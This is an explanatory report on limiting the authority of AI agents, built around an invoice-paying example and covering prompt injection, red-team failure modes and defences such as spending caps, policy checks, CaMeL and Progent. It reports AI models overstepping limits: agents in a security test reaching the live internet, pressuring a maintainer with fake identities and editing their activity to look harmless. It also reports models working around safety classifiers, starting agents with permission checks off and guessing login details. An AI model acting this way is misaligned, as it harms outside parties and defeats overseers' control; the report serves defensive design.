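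Microsoft (2026) has since published a broader list, which covers agents of every kind and is based on a year of attacks by its own red team. This list also has seven entries, and Kiteworks, which sells data security software, lists them all. The table's illustrative examples apply them to the invoice agent.

| Microsoft's failure mode | What it might mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | The company installs an invoice-reading tool that an attacker has tampered with |
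| Goal hijacking | Text in an invoice leads the agent to change bank details instead of paying |
| Escalation of trust between agents | Another agent claims to act for the finance director, and the invoice agent believes it |
| Visual attack on a computer-using agent | Something on the screen misleads the agent about what it is clicking |
| Contamination of a session's context | False information from one invoice affects how the agent handles the next |
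| Abuse of MCP or plugins | An attacker exploits the software that connects the agent to the accounting system |
| Disclosure of capabilities or architecture | The agent reveals its tools and limits, which helps an attacker plan |

Only the visual attack is specific to agents that view screens. Microsoft gave computer use its own category because these agents are exposed to tricks that criminals previously used on people.

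Agents that call functions have a different weakness, which is the software around the model. Microsoft counts 99 entries for MCP-related software in the public catalogue of security flaws in 2025. Even if a model resists every hidden instruction, an attacker may exploit a flaw in the program that carries its requests, so a rate of 0.0% for tool use covers only part of the risk. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything.

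Users sometimes try to misuse an agent themselves. Anthropic gave its model 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, and it refused 90.3% of the time. Of 112 harmful tasks for an agent with both a screen and a command line, it refused 85.71%. The requests were different, so the difference in rates is little evidence about which interface is riskier. But an agent will sometimes comply when an employee tries to misuse it, and resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent this because the instruction comes from the user.

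### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is trying to mislead it, as with the subscription renewal. These failures are harder to count than cases where an agent obeys a planted instruction, because a tester needs a clear idea of what the user had allowed to judge whether the agent went too far.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives a small example in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*. In June 2026, he asked a coding agent running Fable 5 to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared on a web page. He suggested that it look at the code the page depended on, then left the room. When he came back, the agent had opened the page in his ordinary Firefox browser. It later opened Safari as well. Willison hadn't asked it to use a browser and was fairly sure it couldn't control one.

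Opening the page did no harm and was a sensible way to look for the fault. But Willison thought he was running an agent that only read and edited code, when its command line also let it open programs on his desktop. The same initiative would be much more worrying if the browser were already signed in to a bank or an accounting system.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its new model, describes a test for overreach, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its intended scope to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

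That is a large improvement on a serious problem. But OpenAI measured it with a test it designed itself, after an incident involving its own models, and the test covers only one kind of situation in which an agent might overreach. The result also doesn't separate screen use from function calls, so it doesn't show which version of the invoice agent is more likely to overreach.

Anthropic monitored its model during ordinary work inside the company and found problems in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found that in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

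The 0.01% and 48% rates are compatible because most office work gives an agent no reason to break a rule, while OpenAI's test gave the model a strong reason every time. Anthropic also counted responses rather than whole tasks, and a long task can involve hundreds of responses. If one response in 10,000 were a problem, spread evenly across tasks, an agent that produced 200 responses per task would have a problem in about one task in 50.

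A company may be able to reduce overreach by stating its limits plainly, such as "never change bank details". In Anthropic's automated tests, the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An email that says "the finance director has approved this" could therefore still lead it to overreach.

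Anthropic also found a training fault specific to computer use. Some practice environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related cheating then appeared in environments it hadn't trained on. Anthropic checked all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training. Computer-using agents often encounter login pages, and an employee who guessed a colleague's password to get past one would probably be fired.

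### Agents that acted on the live internet

The most serious cases of overreach in 2026 came from tests of hacking ability. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

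The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models were set a security challenge on two simulated networks. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulation, but in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

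Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about one in five. The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took no such action in their 44 runs combined.

In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

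The one-in-five rate is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination unavailable to the public. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and messages that one agent had left online. At the time of its report, AISI couldn't say how far the agents believed they were still inside a simulation.

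AISI's explanation of why agents overstepped is more useful to an ordinary company than the rate at which they did. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. An invoice agent might face similar but milder pressure when a payment is due today and the supplier's record is locked. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task doesn't fully explain the behavior.

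Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI hadn't thought such instructions clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but this also let them contact strangers.

AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring specifically for watching the agents as they worked. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI now plans to build real-time monitoring that can block such actions, and to require a specific justification before giving an agent internet access.

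## How much authority should an agent get?

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will eventually make one if it does enough work. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent succeeds with probability p each time, and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. Suppose the invoice agent handles 99.9% of invoices correctly (an illustrative figure) and processes 400 a month. The chance that it gets them all right is 0.999^400, or about 67%, so the company should expect at least one mistake in roughly one month out of three. The company therefore has to decide how much damage it is willing to risk from a mistake or a successful attack.

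### Five steps to a decision

OpenAI's security guide supplies most of the questions for this decision, and the World Economic Forum's playbook supplies the categories for sorting the answers. Together they give a procedure with five steps:

1. List everything the agent can reach, including data, systems, actions and outside destinations such as email addresses.
2. Mark the consequential actions.
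3. For each of these, ask whether the agent could complete it without another independent decision.
4. Judge how far the company could reverse the action, and who would have to cooperate.
5. Sort every action into permitted, conditional or prohibited. A conditional action needs something more before it goes ahead, such as a manager's approval.

The list should contain things a user wants done, because a list of clicks would be endless. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), a paper on how much of a program agents can use, likewise counts exporting a video as a capability, but not clicking the export button.

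Here is an illustrative version for the invoice agent, assuming it has a clerk's access.

| Action | Consequential? | Could it finish without another decision? | Can the company reverse it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of approved invoices | Normally not | Yes | Nothing to reverse, unless the data leaves the company | Permitted |
| Pay an approved invoice of up to £2,000 | Yes | Yes | Usually, if the money went to a genuine supplier | Permitted |
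| Pay an approved invoice above £2,000 | Yes | No, the bank asks a manager to confirm | Usually, but a larger sum is at stake | Conditional |
| Email a supplier about a mismatch | Yes, since it speaks for the company | Yes | No | Conditional |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes | The change, but perhaps not payments made in the meantime | Prohibited |
| Renew a subscription | Yes | Yes | Only on the contract's terms | Prohibited |

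The table includes renewing a subscription only because OpenAI thought of it. A company can't foresee every sub-goal an agent might set, so it should treat any action not in the table as prohibited.

Some checks that look reassuring don't count as "independent" in the third step. A second agent that reads the same doctored invoice, for example, may fall for the same trick. Zhu and Cai likewise argue that when one agent criticises another's work, a critic that sees the same misleading context is not an external verifier.

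Sorting actions one at a time can also miss dangers that come from combining them, so OpenAI advises companies to review an agent's abilities together as well as individually. For example, an agent that can both read confidential records and send messages could leak those records, while an agent with only one of these abilities is fairly safe.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI suggests comparing deployments by three measures:

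- **Reachable surface:** everything the agent can read or do, and everywhere it can send data.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that the enforced controls still leave possible.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most serious result the agent can bring about before the next independent decision.

One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. If a person must approve every message, the agent can draft messages but can't send them on its own. But it has still read the records and may have another permitted way to pass the data on, so its blast radius includes disclosure.

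Giving the invoice agent a restricted account instead of the clerk's login reduces what it can access. A spending cap leaves the agent's access unchanged but reduces the harm it can do.

Companies can easily underestimate the maximum completed effect by assuming somebody will notice a problem, because the agent can act before anyone notices.

### Putting a number on the exposure

Suppose the company caps each payment at £2,000, the agent can make 30 payments an hour, and staff take four hours to detect a problem. (All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.) The most the company could lose is:

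£2,000 × 30 payments an hour × 4 hours = £240,000

A daily cap of £20,000 cuts the exposure to that amount per day. The agent would reach the cap after ten payments of the maximum size, which would take 20 minutes.

The daily cap helps even more when staff are slow to detect a problem. AISI's agents misbehaved for three days before its staff found out, and a company without a security team might take longer.

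| Limits in force | Loss if staff notice after four hours | Loss if staff notice after three full days |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 per payment, 30 payments an hour | £240,000 | £4,320,000 |
| The same, plus £20,000 a day | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| The same, but a person must check each day's payments before the next day's allowance opens | £20,000 | Still £20,000, if the first day's check finds the problem |

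An ordinary daily cap resets automatically at midnight, so it slows losses but doesn't stop them. A mandatory daily check adds the independent decision that OpenAI's measure requires.

The hourly limit is also far too high. The company pays 400 invoices over about 20 working days, or about 20 a day, and at 30 payments an hour the agent could finish a day's work in 40 minutes. A limit of five an hour would reduce the four-hour exposure to £40,000, even without a daily cap, and would still allow 40 payments in an eight-hour day.

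Caps can also block genuine payments. With 20 invoices a day, a £20,000 daily cap allows an average of £1,000 each. If many invoices fall due at the end of the month, the agent will reach the cap before paying them all, and someone will have to pay the rest by hand or explain the delay to suppliers.

A company with several agents should add up their exposures. The Forum warns that many of an organisation's agents may share one model, so a single flaw can affect them all at once. Five agents with this daily cap could together lose £100,000 in a day.

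### What the supplier list adds, and what no cap covers

An approved-supplier list limits where the money can go. If the accounting system pays only bank accounts on that list, the agent could still wrongly send out £20,000 in a day, but the money would go to businesses the company deals with. They can usually refund it or set it against the next bill, whereas a fraudster would keep it.

The list protects the company only if the agent can't edit it, which is one reason to prohibit the agent from changing bank details. The list doesn't help if a listed supplier is dishonest, or if a fraudster altered the supplier's record before the agent started work.

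Neither control limits harm that doesn't involve a payment. Without spending anything, an agent can send the company's supplier prices to a competitor, or change a supplier's bank details and so redirect every later payment to that supplier, including those made by clerks. The subscription renewal might cost £30 a month, well under any cap, but bind the company for three years.

To limit disclosure, OpenAI recommends restricting what the agent can read and where it can send that information. The invoice agent needs bank details only for suppliers with payments due, so the company can withhold the other suppliers' details. The agent doesn't need an email account to pay invoices, so the company can leave that out and drop the emailing row from its table.

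### Levels of autonomy

Several published scales offer a quicker answer. A company finds its agent's level or score and looks up the matching controls. The best known recent scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels named after the user's role. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level |
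|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk makes the payments, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and makes the payments but asks the clerk's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the clerk can only watch the log or switch it off |

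Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, regardless of how capable it is. A very capable agent can work at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, shows how this differs from an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which autonomy rises as AI becomes more capable. Feng's view is more useful to a company because it means that a model upgrade alone doesn't justify reducing supervision.

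But the levels don't measure authority, so an agent that formats reports and one that pays suppliers could both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's access to tools as a separate matter. They also leave open how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to need approval. In the five-step procedure, the company marks those actions in advance, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgment.

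The levels also leave out how long permission lasts. Zhu and Cai, who think a single ladder of autonomy hides the main causes of risk, point out that an agent's permission can outlast the circumstances that justified it. For example, a scheduled agent may keep paying a supplier under a policy the company has since changed. An expiry date on the permission would make someone review it.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), combines Feng's levels with 12 other scores from 1 to 3, including scores for the agent's authority to act, the systems it reaches and the reversibility of its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious danger. An agent at Feng's level 5 also goes into the highest tier automatically.

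The framework's example shows how much a rating depends on who does the scoring. Liu and colleagues rate a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, as medium risk. They give it a 1 for authority to act, which they define as "read-only or advisory", and a 1 for reversibility, which they define as fully reversible. But under their definitions, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, so an agent that pays invoices should probably be in the highest tier. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results.

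### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with one danger, prompt injection, and is much easier to apply. It names three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

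Meta explains the reasoning with the example of an email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three restrictions stops the attack: the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it has no access to private mail, or it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The invoice agent has all three properties if it reads suppliers' invoices, uses the accounting system and makes payments. The company could have the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release, or it could keep the suppliers' documents away from the agent. Keeping them away is easier with function calls, because a tool can return only the invoice number, supplier, amount and due date from the company's own records. When an agent works on a screen, the supplier's document may be open beside the payment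 form. A program that compares each payment with the approved invoice might also count as the reliable check that Meta requires.

The rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and Meta says it supplements least privilege without replacing it. The subscription renewal involved no attacker, so an agent could satisfy the rule and still sign the contract. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the possible harm. One of Meta's acceptable designs is a coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change production systems, where it could do a great deal of damage by accident.

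### The choice of surface is part of the grant

Letting an agent use a screen usually gives it more authority than the task requires, so a company should choose between screen access and structured calls as carefully as it sets the spending cap. Zhu and Cai recommend structured calls wherever their meaning and authorisation are adequate, with the screen as a fallback under the same policy. The call that paid Hartley Paper meets both conditions.

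Reliability is now a weaker argument for this advice, since Aggarwal and Welleck found little difference between the two surfaces when both offered the same operations. The remaining argument is that a company can check and limit function calls more easily. But ready-made tools often lack operations the job needs. In the desktop test by Zhou and colleagues, the original command library could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the scoring program checked.

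*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost on 729 office tasks. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three business platforms they used. They tested the same models with widely used MCP tools, with a command line and with a web browser. They also gave two of the models a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

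| How the agent acted | Tasks completed | Average model cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| One general API tool | 79.2% | $0.25 |
| Command line | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Web browser | 79.9% | $3.97 |

The ready-made tools did badly mainly because they were incomplete. On ServiceNow's platform, 210 of the 330 tasks needed an operation that no tool offered. Even on the tasks that every kind of agent could attempt, Opus 4.6 completed 60.0% with the ready-made tools and 78.7% with the browser, because many tools let it fill in only some of a record's fields.

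The general API tool did about as well as the browser at a sixteenth of the cost, but it gives the agent much more authority than a short list of tools would. A harness can read the tool's requests, but the agent can still request anything its access key permits. Structured access can therefore be broad, and a company that chooses a general tool has to restrict the key. Bechard and colleagues similarly recommend giving agents that use a command line an account with limited permissions, because blocking particular commands does little good.

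A short list of tools may also restrict an agent less than it appears to. On 12 tasks, an agent with the ready-made tools created a script and ran it on the platform's server to reach data that none of the tools exposed. A company that lists what its agent can reach should therefore include what the agent could reach through anything it builds with its tools.

Using an API instead of a browser can save a lot of money. On ERPNext, a business-management system and the closest of the three platforms to accounting software, Opus 4.6 cost $6.49 a task through the browser and $0.25 through the general API tool. It completed 81.6% of the tasks through the browser and 77.8% through the API tool, a difference that may be due to chance. At those prices, 400 tasks a month would cost about $2,600 through the browser and $100 through the API. An API connection that cost $10,000 to build (an illustrative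 figure) would pay for itself in about four months. Newer models will have different prices, and paying an invoice may be simpler than the average task in the test.

Bechard and colleagues advise starting with the API and using the browser for the few tasks where it is much more direct. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user. The browser agent did this in two clicks, while the command-line agent never got it to work. A company might prefer that agents can't do this from the command line, since few agents should impersonate staff. An operation available only on screen needs the same scrutiny as any other before a company lets an agent use it.

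Telling an agent to prefer structured access may not be enough to make it do so. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both a command line and a browser, it used the browser for 82% of its actions on ServiceNow, despite instructions to prefer the command line for data operations. They ran no attacks, so their results favor the API on cost but provide little evidence about its safety.

The advice works well for the invoice agent because three tools cover the whole job, so the company loses little by leaving everything else out. An agent that handles whatever staff ask of it would need many more tools. The company would have to choose between building them, giving the agent wider access to the API, and letting it operate the screen.

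### Who decides, and who owns the result

OpenAI says that the person or organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. A supplier that hosts the agent is responsible for the security of its service, but the customer still decides who may use the agent, what it may access and when it needs approval. This division benefits OpenAI, which is such a supplier, but it is reasonable because only the customer knows which payments it meant to authorise.

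The Forum wants the customer's organisation to name an owner for each of five jobs: defining the agent's role, granting its authority, accepting the risk, supervising consequential events and approving material changes. It makes the deployment owner, who defines what the agent is for, accountable for the results. Risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation, and engineers define the controls that enforce it.

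In the invoice company, the natural owner is the head of accounts payable, whose team knows what an ordinary invoice looks like and would have to recover a mistaken payment. But that person also gains most from a fast agent, so someone else, such as the finance director, should accept the risk and set the caps. Engineers can say whether the accounting system can enforce a £20,000 limit, but finance should decide whether the company can afford to lose that much.

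Ownership gets harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. Under the Forum's rule, an agent can't delegate authority it doesn't have, and the agent receiving the work may do only what both agents are authorised to do. If a purchasing agent with no authority to pay asks the invoice agent for a payment, the invoice agent should refuse.

### Starting narrow

The Forum recommends starting with tasks where errors have minor, reversible consequences and people agree on what a good result looks like. By that standard, paying invoices is a poor first job for an agent. The company could first have the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release, then let it pay invoices under £500 to suppliers the company has paid before.

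People quickly notice a limit that is too tight, because the agent stops and somebody complains, but they may not notice one that is too loose until money is lost. Companies also find it hard to take authority back. Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, said that organisations planning to restrict an agent later rarely do.

The main objection is that staff will bypass a tool that gets in their way. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. Suppose the £500 limit leaves a clerk with 150 invoices a month to pay by hand. The clerk might install an AI browser extension and let it use the accounting system under the clerk's own login. The extension would have none of the official agent's limits, and the company might not know it existed.

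OpenAI gives no figures for how often people turn to unofficial tools when an agent is too restricted, but the risk is plausible enough to affect how a company sets its limits. The best response is to let the agent finish the whole job it is permitted to do. If it can pay every routine invoice, the clerk has little reason to use another tool, even if the agent can't change bank details. An agent that stops at every third invoice is a nuisance. OpenAI also recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, so that they can request one instead of using an unofficial tool.

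Some staff will build their own agents anyway, and the Forum accepts that useful ones may spread. It suggests bringing these agents under formal governance once they interact with the organisation's systems, work across teams or perform consequential actions. The clerk's browser extension would therefore need formal governance once it made a payment.

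## What controls does a function-calling agent need?

The company has decided that its invoice agent may pay approved invoices of up to £2,000 and may never change bank details. (All figures in the invoice example are illustrative.) It could rely only on the agent's prompt to enforce those limits. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with an agent running GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks succeeded in 22% of malicious tasks when the agent had no protection, 17% when its prompt contained a security policy, and 4% when separate software enforced the policy on every tool call.

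So the company needs checks outside the model. Its payment to Hartley Paper can pass through five of them on the way to the bank, starting from the request the model produces:

`submit_payment(invoice="2041", supplier="Hartley Paper", amount=1840.00, account="...7702")`

### Is the tool approved?

The harness first looks for the tool in a register, a list of the tools that the company has reviewed, and blocks the call if the tool isn't there. OpenAI recommends recording each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. For example, the entry for `submit_payment` might name the head of accounts payable as owner, describe the effect as sending money from the company's account, and list the invoice agent as the only user.

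Blocking unknown tools matters because agents can find new ones through MCP. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of them take actions.

A company should also register each action separately, even when several come from one familiar product. An accounting connector, for example, might let an agent search invoices, pay them and create user accounts. Approving invoice searches is no reason to let the agent create accounts.

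### Are the arguments well formed?

Next, the harness checks the arguments against the tool's definition. The invoice number must contain only digits, the amount must be a positive number with no more than two decimal places, and the account number must have the right length. A request to pay "all" fails this check, as does a request with a field that the tool doesn't define.

This catches garbled requests, but a fraudster's account number has the right length too.

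### Does the payment belong to the task?

The third check is a policy decision about this particular call. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting everything an agent does once it has signed in. The rule for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
ALLOW submit_payment
WHEN  task.purpose = "pay approved invoices"
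  AND invoice is in task.invoices
  AND invoice.status = "approved"
  AND invoice.paid = false
  AND supplier = invoice.supplier
  AND amount = invoice.amount
  AND amount <= 2000.00
  AND account = supplier_record.account
OTHERWISE block, and tell the agent which condition failed
```

The rule follows the pattern of Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that limits agents' tool calls by blocking any call that no rule allows. The company therefore doesn't need a rule against renewing subscriptions, because a renewal has no approved invoice and is blocked by default.

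The payment to Hartley Paper meets every condition. An ordinary program can evaluate the rule without a language model, so clever wording in an invoice can't change the result. But the result can still be wrong if the company's records are wrong.

The company could also remove most of the arguments from `submit_payment`. If the function took only an invoice number and looked up the rest itself, the agent couldn't supply a wrong account. But the company would lose a warning sign, because an agent that submits the wrong account has probably misread something or been tricked.

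Developers are starting to standardise when agent systems apply such a rule. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software security organisation. The standard defines points before and after each tool call at which a separate "guardian" can intervene, but it does not specify the guardian's rules.

### A credential for one job

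After the policy check, the payment tool needs a credential that the accounting system will accept. The simplest choice is a permanent access key, but anyone who steals it can use it for anything it permits until someone cancels it. OpenAI recommends starting with a task token and exchanging it for something narrower. For the invoice agent, the exchange could work as follows:

1. A clerk starts the day's payments. The company's identity service issues a task token that records the clerk, the running agent and the purpose of the work.
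2. The agent requests the payment to Hartley Paper, and the policy check allows it.
3. The harness sends the task token to the identity service and gets back a credential that can only submit payments in the accounting system and expires after five minutes.
4. The payment tool uses the credential. The task token expires when the day's payments are finished.

The exchange lets the company refuse a request before a working credential exists. OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the text the model reads, which prevents a hidden instruction from making the model reveal them.

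Recording the clerk in the token helps with a security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose an intern who may not pay invoices asks the agent to pay one. If the payment tool uses its own key with broad permissions, the accounting system accepts the request and pays. But if the token identifies the intern, the identity service can refuse the exchange.

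The credential limits the agent to submitting payments, but the policy rule is still needed to determine which invoices the agent may pay.

### A limit in the accounting system

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which for a payment means the accounting system. That system can enforce the company's payment caps and reject a second payment for the same invoice. These limits still work if the harness has a bug or a thief uses the credential from another program. The duplicate check especially belongs in the accounting system, because two requests sent a moment apart could both reach the policy check while the invoice is still unpaid.

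The request could also change between the policy check and the payment. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses this by tying each approval to one exact request. In the paper's example, an agent sends an invoice to a manager. A trusted program arranges the recipient, the invoice version and other details in a fixed order, then uses a secret key to compute a short code from them. The approval applies only to that code. Just before the invoice is sent, a second trusted program recomputes the code. If the recipient has changed, the codes differ and the invoice isn't sent. The second program also rejects approvals that have expired or already been used.

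*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds another check of the current records at the moment of the action. With that check, a manager could still stop the payment of invoice 2041 by withdrawing approval a second before it is made.

### What MCP authorisation covers

If the agent reaches the accounting system through MCP, the protocol handles part of this. Zhu and Wang explain that MCP's authorisation specification covers requests sent over HTTP and lets a server require specific permissions for specific operations. The accounting server could therefore accept a token with read permission for a supplier lookup but require payment permission for `submit_payment`.

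The company has to supply its own rules for deciding whether invoice 2041 belongs to today's task and whether it is still approved when the payment is made, because the specification doesn't cover either question.

The November version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional and advised developers not to apply it to tools that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the agent. These tools must get their credentials another way, often from the machine's settings, which brings back the problem of ambient authority.

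The MCP project released a new version in July 2026, and its announcement lists "authorization hardening" among the changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers also no longer keep a session for each connection, so a server that needs to track earlier calls gives the agent an identifier to send back as an ordinary argument. If the accounting server uses such an identifier for a batch of payments, the company's rule should confirm that the batch belongs to the invoice agent's current task.

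Even with a better protocol, someone must decide who trusts whom. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment may involve several systems and organisations, not just a user and an application.

### Why hiding a tool isn't enough

It is worth leaving a tool off the list the harness sends to the model, because a model is less likely to request a tool it hasn't seen. But the tool still works, and anything that can reach the server may be able to call it by name. Zhu and Wang cite research by Li and colleagues showing that scripted programs can get around protection that relies only on hiding tools. The server therefore also has to check permission on each call.

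Hiding a tool from an agent is different from withholding access. If the agent's credential can't change bank details, a hidden request to change them fails even if the agent finds the right tool.

Hiding tools also can't protect the ones an agent needs. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that chooses a set of tools at the start of each task and removes the rest. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that contains hidden instructions. The tool filter let more attacks through than Progent, and agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with it, because it could only keep or remove a tool. An agent that pays invoices must have the payment tool, so a control has to check the arguments the agent passes to it.

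### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The checks described so far act after the model has read the fraudster's text and perhaps been misled by it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, instead prevents that text from determining which actions the agent takes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and tracks where each value came from.

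Suppose suppliers want the reference number on their invoice to appear on the payment, so the company adds a reference field to `submit_payment`. A clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 2041 with the right reference. The first model's plan fetches the invoice's details from the company's records, looks up the supplier's account, extracts the reference from the supplier's document and submits the payment. The second model handles only the extraction. If the document contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the instruction may mislead the second model, but that model can't add a step to the plan, so the worst it can do is return a wrong reference.

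Separating the models isn't enough, because if the plan took the account number from the supplier's document, a fraudster could redirect the payment without changing any of the steps. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and checks those labels before every tool call. A company could forbid payments whose account number or amount came from an untrusted document.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole plan against some rules before it runs, such as a rule that the agent must compare an invoice with the purchase order before paying. CaMeL alone checks one call at a time, so a plan that breaks a rule at the last step wastes the earlier work. The extension can reject such a plan at the start and have the model repair it, but it may block some safe plans.

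CaMeL has blocked attacks very well in tests, but findings differ on how much it reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and that the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without CaMeL. When Ma and Schmid tested it on the same benchmark in 2026, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks. In their main comparison, an unprotected agent completed 70.1%.

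CaMeL did even worse on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark whose tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROPE* that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models they tried. In one task, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John, but a plan written before the email is opened can't include them.

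Those four models date from 2024 and 2025, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the cost will fall as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning will help less when the necessary steps are in an email the agent hasn't read yet. The invoice agent doesn't have this problem, because it follows the same steps for every payment.

### Checking each call instead

Progent and AIRGuard check each tool call as the agent makes it, and they let the agent change its plan. They were designed for assistants that handle too many kinds of request for anyone to write all the rules in advance.

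Progent has a language model write the first set of rules from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, but it can't put all of them into force. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that compares logical conditions, makes this test. For example, once the agent has learned that its user is called "alice" on the messaging service Slack, Progent can restrict Slack messages to that name automatically. If a hidden instruction then persuades the model to propose a rule for emailing a stranger, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, which needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

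Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, even though they approved every expansion automatically. On ASB, a second benchmark of agents under attack, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Human-written rules reduced the figure to zero, which is encouraging for a company whose agent has one narrow job.

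AIRGuard requires an agent's authority to come from the user's task, the organisation's policy or explicit consent. The agent can use information from a document, but the document's contents can't authorise an action. AIRGuard translates each tool call into a common form that records the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it. It then checks whether the task covers the action and estimates the risk. It can block a call or run it in isolation if the estimated risk is high, but it doesn't allow a call outside the task just because the estimated risk is low.

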